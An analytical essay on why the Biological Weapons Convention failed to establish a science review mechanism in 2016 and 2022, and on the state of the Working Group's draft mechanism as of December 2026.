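In autumn 2020, the United States said it wanted a review to identify scientific advances of concern, assess how someone could use them for weapons, and find ways to manage the risks while protecting the benefits. The Trench calls this the most concrete account any government gave of a mechanism's functions, but says it could make consensus harder. The US account leaves other governments little room to read their own interests into the plan. It also ties the review closely to Article III, which bans helping others to acquire biological weapons, and many NAM members object to the controls on technology transfers that exporting countries base on that article.

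The survey supports part of this criticism. Every respondent wanted the mechanism to examine risks, so the American focus on them would be a problem only if the mechanism did little else.

In November 2020 the United States also suggested a new ISU post to help implement Article X. The Trench describes this as a significant step towards a bargain, because supporters of a science review and supporters of more cooperation would each get a member of staff. However, two posts at UNIDIR's price would cost about $377,000 a year, compared with about $905,000 for the existing unit.

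The pandemic delayed the next MX2 until September 2021. CBW Events' *MX1 on cooperation and assistance* (2021), a collection of daily reports that also covers MX2, reports that the meeting received so many papers on a review mechanism that the chair, Kazuhiro Nakai of Japan, held a separate discussion of them. He had already circulated a chart comparing the proposals. Russia presented an updated version of its Scientific Advisory Committee. Germany brought in UNIDIR to explain the three models, and the United States submitted the results of US-funded seminars run by the Federation of American Scientists. Switzerland observed that the apparent choice between two models was becoming a search for a balance between inclusiveness and manageability. Several other speakers supported a hybrid.

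Iran pointed out that science review had already become more extensive since MX2 was created. It also raised the possibility of establishing a cooperation committee in parallel with a review mechanism. Venezuela had proposed such a committee on behalf of the NAM in November 2020, to promote and monitor the implementation of Article X. In 2015 Iran had wanted a legally binding instrument to come first, so its mention of a parallel committee at least suggested a different kind of deal. Accepting a committee that monitored other countries' technology transfers would still have been a major concession for many Western governments.

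The United Kingdom submitted a 12-page science and technology report on 23 September 2022, before that year's review conference, according to the CBW Events catalogue.

According to IAP (2024), delegates broadly understood by the time of the conference that any mechanism would be a hybrid of a body open to all states parties and a smaller group of experts. They still had to agree on who would choose the experts.

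## Why was no mechanism created, and what passed to the Working Group?

The Eighth Review Conference met in Geneva from 7 to 25 November 2016. The president's draft of the final document proposed an open expert process on science, which was closer to the American and British plans than to Russia's committee, but the process was dropped during the negotiations. *Biological arms control*, Hart's review of that year for the research institute SIPRI, reports that states parties agreed to keep meeting once a year and extended the ISU's mandate, but planned no meetings of experts. They left any further programme to a meeting in late 2017.

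Hart writes that Iran blocked consensus because it wanted the conference to agree to negotiations on compliance that would build partly on the draft protocol. Jean Pascal Zanders, the researcher behind The Trench, writes that Iran forced the removal of many passages about future work, then objected to the annex that listed activities for the next few years. Many other NAM members had expected more from the conference, and members of all three regional groups blamed a single delegation.

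CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) also holds Iran responsible. It reports that Iran argued in 2016 that a substantial programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable with the status quo, and so less likely to move towards a legally binding agreement. This fits Iran's paper of December 2015, which said that monitoring science was a job for a body created by such an agreement. Hart says many people did not understand why Iran also insisted on closing meetings to non-governmental organisations and observers.

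The main loss was the programme of future work, including science. According to CBW Events, delegates quickly adapted the 2011 review of the treaty's articles, and the 2022 conference started work on its own declaration from the text that states parties had adopted by consensus in 2016. The failure was therefore less complete than it sounds in Hart, who writes that the conference could not agree on a final declaration, or in Zanders, who writes that it ended without a review of the treaty.

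Iran objected to the programme as a whole, so the outcome is weak evidence of how states parties would have voted on a science body alone. Without Iran's objection, they might have had an open annual process in 2017, but probably not a standing committee, because they still disagreed about who should sit on one.

### The rescue of December 2017

The review conference had asked the 2017 Meeting of States Parties to try to agree on a programme, which avoided the usual objection that annual meetings cannot take such decisions. Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the meeting and later called the result "not an easy outcome". The new programme included MX2 but no advisory body.

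Governments could present their designs at MX2 but could not act on them before the next review conference. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who chaired the 2018 Meeting of States Parties, told the 2022 conference that the programme had produced plenty of substance and made very little use of it. In 2019 his successor, Yann Hwang of France, worked with the chairs of the expert meetings to collect that year's proposals so that later meetings could take them up. One delegation blocked publication of the collection as an official document without explaining why, and it appeared on the meeting's website instead.

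### Three weeks in 2022

When the Ninth Review Conference opened on 28 November 2022, a science review mechanism had better prospects than at the previous conference. Almost every government that mentioned the subject in the opening debate wanted a regular review. Iran said that any review "should have tangible results for developing states". Gjorgjinski, now the conference's facilitator for science, had worked with delegates for months on terms of reference and rules of procedure for a scientific body, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

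The United States had also changed its position. In late 2021 it proposed a process to examine compliance that could lead to talks on verification, and it now accepted a body for international cooperation, which it had previously opposed. The NAM proposed a cooperation committee but left out the part Western governments had most disliked, the power to scrutinise refused exports.

The science body then changed name and lost detail in the last week:

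| Date | Name in the text | What the text offered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December | Scientific Advisory Process | A hybrid model, with a science officer among four new ISU posts |
| 14 December | Scientific Advisory Board | A hybrid with many details removed, and a science officer among two new posts |
| 15 December | Scientific Advisory Group | An open group and a small Scientific Reporting Committee, with the same two posts |
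| 16 December (adopted) | None | A promise to develop a mechanism, and one new post with no specified tasks |

Under the draft of 15 December, states parties would have decided to have a science body, but it could not have started work straight away. Mackby and Katakam write that the draft would have allowed work to start immediately, but they also say that the Working Group would first have had to recommend the body's mandate, composition and funding. States parties instead adopted a text in which they only agreed to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it.

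It is only partly clear who was responsible for the cuts. On 6 December, at least one delegation strongly criticised the science proposal in a closed meeting, but CBW Events doesn't name it. On 14 December, Iran openly rejected most of the section on future work. The following evening, delegates discussed science and cooperation together in informal consultations. They shortened the science text but left the cooperation text mostly intact, and at 11.10pm a much smaller group moved to another room to continue. By 16 December, both texts had lost their substance. Iran is the most likely objector to the science body, which Mackby and Katakam say it had long opposed, but other governments may have wanted some of the same cuts.

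Iran's explanation had changed since 2016. Asked after the debate on 14 December why it had rejected the package, its delegation immediately cited "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. Cuba and other NAM members also complained at the conference that such measures denied them vaccines, materials and equipment in breach of Article X.

### Russia and the laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and accused the United States of involvement with biological weapons laboratories there. A formal consultative meeting of states parties in September reached no conclusion on the allegations, and the UN Security Council then rejected Russia's draft resolution for an investigation. CBW Events reports that experts familiar with peaceful biological research saw nothing in the published material inconsistent with such research.

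At the conference, Russia wanted the final declaration to say that its allegations needed further investigation. The president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, held closed consultations until the early hours of 16 December but did not find a text that everyone could accept. Later that day he asked whether states parties agreed to the declaration and the review of the treaty's articles. Russia said it did not agree, and Bencini dropped both from the document. Russia's delegate afterwards blamed an unnamed country, presumably the United States, and the American delegation walked out during the closing statements.

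The dispute explains the loss of the declaration much better than the loss of the science body, which was in a different part of the document. Russia had also promoted its own proposal for a scientific committee since 2016. The war probably hurt the science body's chances indirectly, because delegates treated the parts of the document as one package and the laboratory dispute took up time in the last days. Bencini had been in the job for only four months when the conference opened, and several delegates withdrew from the meetings because they had COVID-19.

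### Why both attempts failed

The consensus rule made both failures possible. Under it, states parties can save a final document by deleting whatever any one of them opposes, so a proposal with very wide support can disappear on the last day. Countries other than Iran have also used the rule. Zanders recalls that in 2011 Spain blocked a modest budget increase for the ISU at the last moment, despite a common EU position in favour. But the rule doesn't explain why a government would want to block a science review.

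The best explanation for the failure to create a mechanism in 2016 is that Iran wanted a binding agreement first. This explanation fits 2022 less well, because the package rejected that year would have put verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades and also offered much on Article X. If Iran's main concern was sanctions, as its delegation said, no change to the design of the science body could have satisfied Iran.

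Disagreement over membership mattered more in 2016 than in 2022, by which time most delegations accepted a hybrid. CBW Events thought a few hours of negotiation could settle the differences among supporters of the package. Some of the remaining confusion arose because the drafters had removed the details, which left delegates asking how the parts of the science body would fit together.

Zanders argues that without an organisation to run the Convention there is "no rack to hang a mechanism on". This makes any science body harder to set up. The 2022 drafts addressed the problem in practice by proposing a science officer at the ISU, though the ISU was itself temporary. Some states wanted to give it a permanent mandate that year, but others blocked this, arguing that a future binding agreement should replace it. The lack of an organisation therefore partly results from the same dispute over a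 binding agreement.

Money affected how large the proposed mechanisms were more than whether they were adopted. The Convention cost $1.8 million a year, and 54 states parties paid less than $100 each in 2021, according to Mackby and Katakam. The ISU told the conference that a country paying $7,000 would pay about $8,000 the next year under the new programme, and states parties accepted the increase. They had also improved the treaty's finances since 2016, partly by creating a Working Capital Fund.

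Zanders distinguishes between "external consensus", agreement that a mechanism is needed, and "internal consensus", agreement on its purpose, membership and products. In 2021, he expected views on purpose and functions to converge only after all states parties had accepted the need. But in 2022, most governments had settled on a hybrid before every government had agreed to have a mechanism at all. The lack of external consensus seems to be the main reason for both failures. At least one government would not accept the package without something else that it wanted more, so a better design for the science body could not have secured its agreement.

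### What the Working Group inherited

The final document gave the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention seven topics and 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026. It asked the group to develop specific measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", and encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025. It also said that implementing the measures should support international cooperation and economic development.

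In the document, states parties also promised to develop one mechanism for science and another for Article X, but the Working Group had to make "appropriate recommendations" before they could establish either. Pairing the two gives countries that care mainly about cooperation a reason to support the science body. But a dispute over trade can also hold up the science body, even when nobody objects to its design.

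The United Kingdom, Russia and Iran submitted papers on science review to the Working Group's August 2023 session. A 2024 non-paper (an informal draft) again used the hybrid design. The group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a first combined draft covering all seven topics in August 2025. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven sessions up to December 2025, by which time the group had missed its target date.

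Turnover among diplomats made the work harder. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes efforts before the 2022 conference to teach delegates how scientific advice works. Perhaps only a handful of the government delegates present in February 2026 had taken part.

### The draft of August 2026

The latest draft, which the ISU circulated on 27 August 2026, has a large Review Group, a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, and temporary working groups on particular subjects. A comparison with the earlier plans shows how much the negotiators have borrowed:

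| Feature | Russia, 2016 | Germany, 2019 | Hybrid model, 2021 | Draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large body | None | None | Open meeting of experts | Review Group |
| Small body | 20 members (provisional) | 21 members | 20 members | Up to 25 members |
| Who appoints the small body | Regional groups | Review conference | Chair of the annual meeting | Review conference |
| Extra expertise | Temporary working groups | Roster of up to 60 | Open meeting | Review Group and temporary working groups |

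The two-part structure comes from the hybrid model, but many of the working arrangements resemble those in Russia's plan. As in that plan, experts would serve in an individual capacity, and outside observers would need written permission to attend. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. The common budget would pay for experts on the Reporting Committee, while temporary working groups could also use voluntary contributions. According to CBW Events, however, Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had objected to the overall direction of the talks in recent sessions.

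The temporary working groups improve on the old arrangement because they could react to new developments between review conferences. They would normally need 60 days' notice to meet, but their members could agree to meet sooner. Appointing the experts is again the weak point. Under a procedure that gained support in February, governments would nominate experts, the mechanism's chair would compile a list in consultation with them, and the review conference would adopt it as a package. A single regional group could not hold up the whole committee, as it could have under Russia's plan, but one country could still block the list at the conference. In the first round, the mechanism's chair would also have to compile the list before the conference had created the mechanism.

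The new body might also be temporary. Under a draft paragraph that Meyer read out in August, review conferences would "decide on the renewal of its mandate", according to a United Nations transcript. Delegates had argued in February over whether the mechanism should need renewal every five years or continue until a review conference ended it. If renewal were required, one country could end the mechanism by objecting.

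Delegates also disagreed about whether the experts' reports should require consensus. Many of those who wanted consensus would accept a report that set out the experts' different views, so this dispute looks solvable. They found it harder to agree on whether the annual Meeting of States Parties could take decisions about the mechanism, and Meyer set that question aside in August along with the general question of consensus. Only the United States opposed a compromise on wording about geographical and gender balance among the experts.

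### The position in December 2026

By the ISU's count, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report's text by the end of the August session. But agreement on each paragraph would remain provisional until they adopted the whole report. On the first day of that session, some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks.

The science text made good progress that week. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested, with some governments seeking easier access to biological materials and technology and others defending their right to refuse exports. Delegates agreed on one paragraph about trade restrictions after negotiators rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, but part of the text under it was still open. The United States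 also objected to letting donors other than states parties, such as the EU, pay into the cooperation fund.

Bencini, who was about to leave Geneva, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". According to CBW Events, individual delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum might be better for this work. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science body against a cooperation body.

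The Working Group was meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026), at the start of its last five scheduled days. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the group adopts its report, the Tenth Review Conference will need to approve the mechanism in 2027. In August, Meyer said the group might have to find ways for that conference to put some of the decisions into effect immediately, because they could otherwise be delayed until the next conference in 2032.
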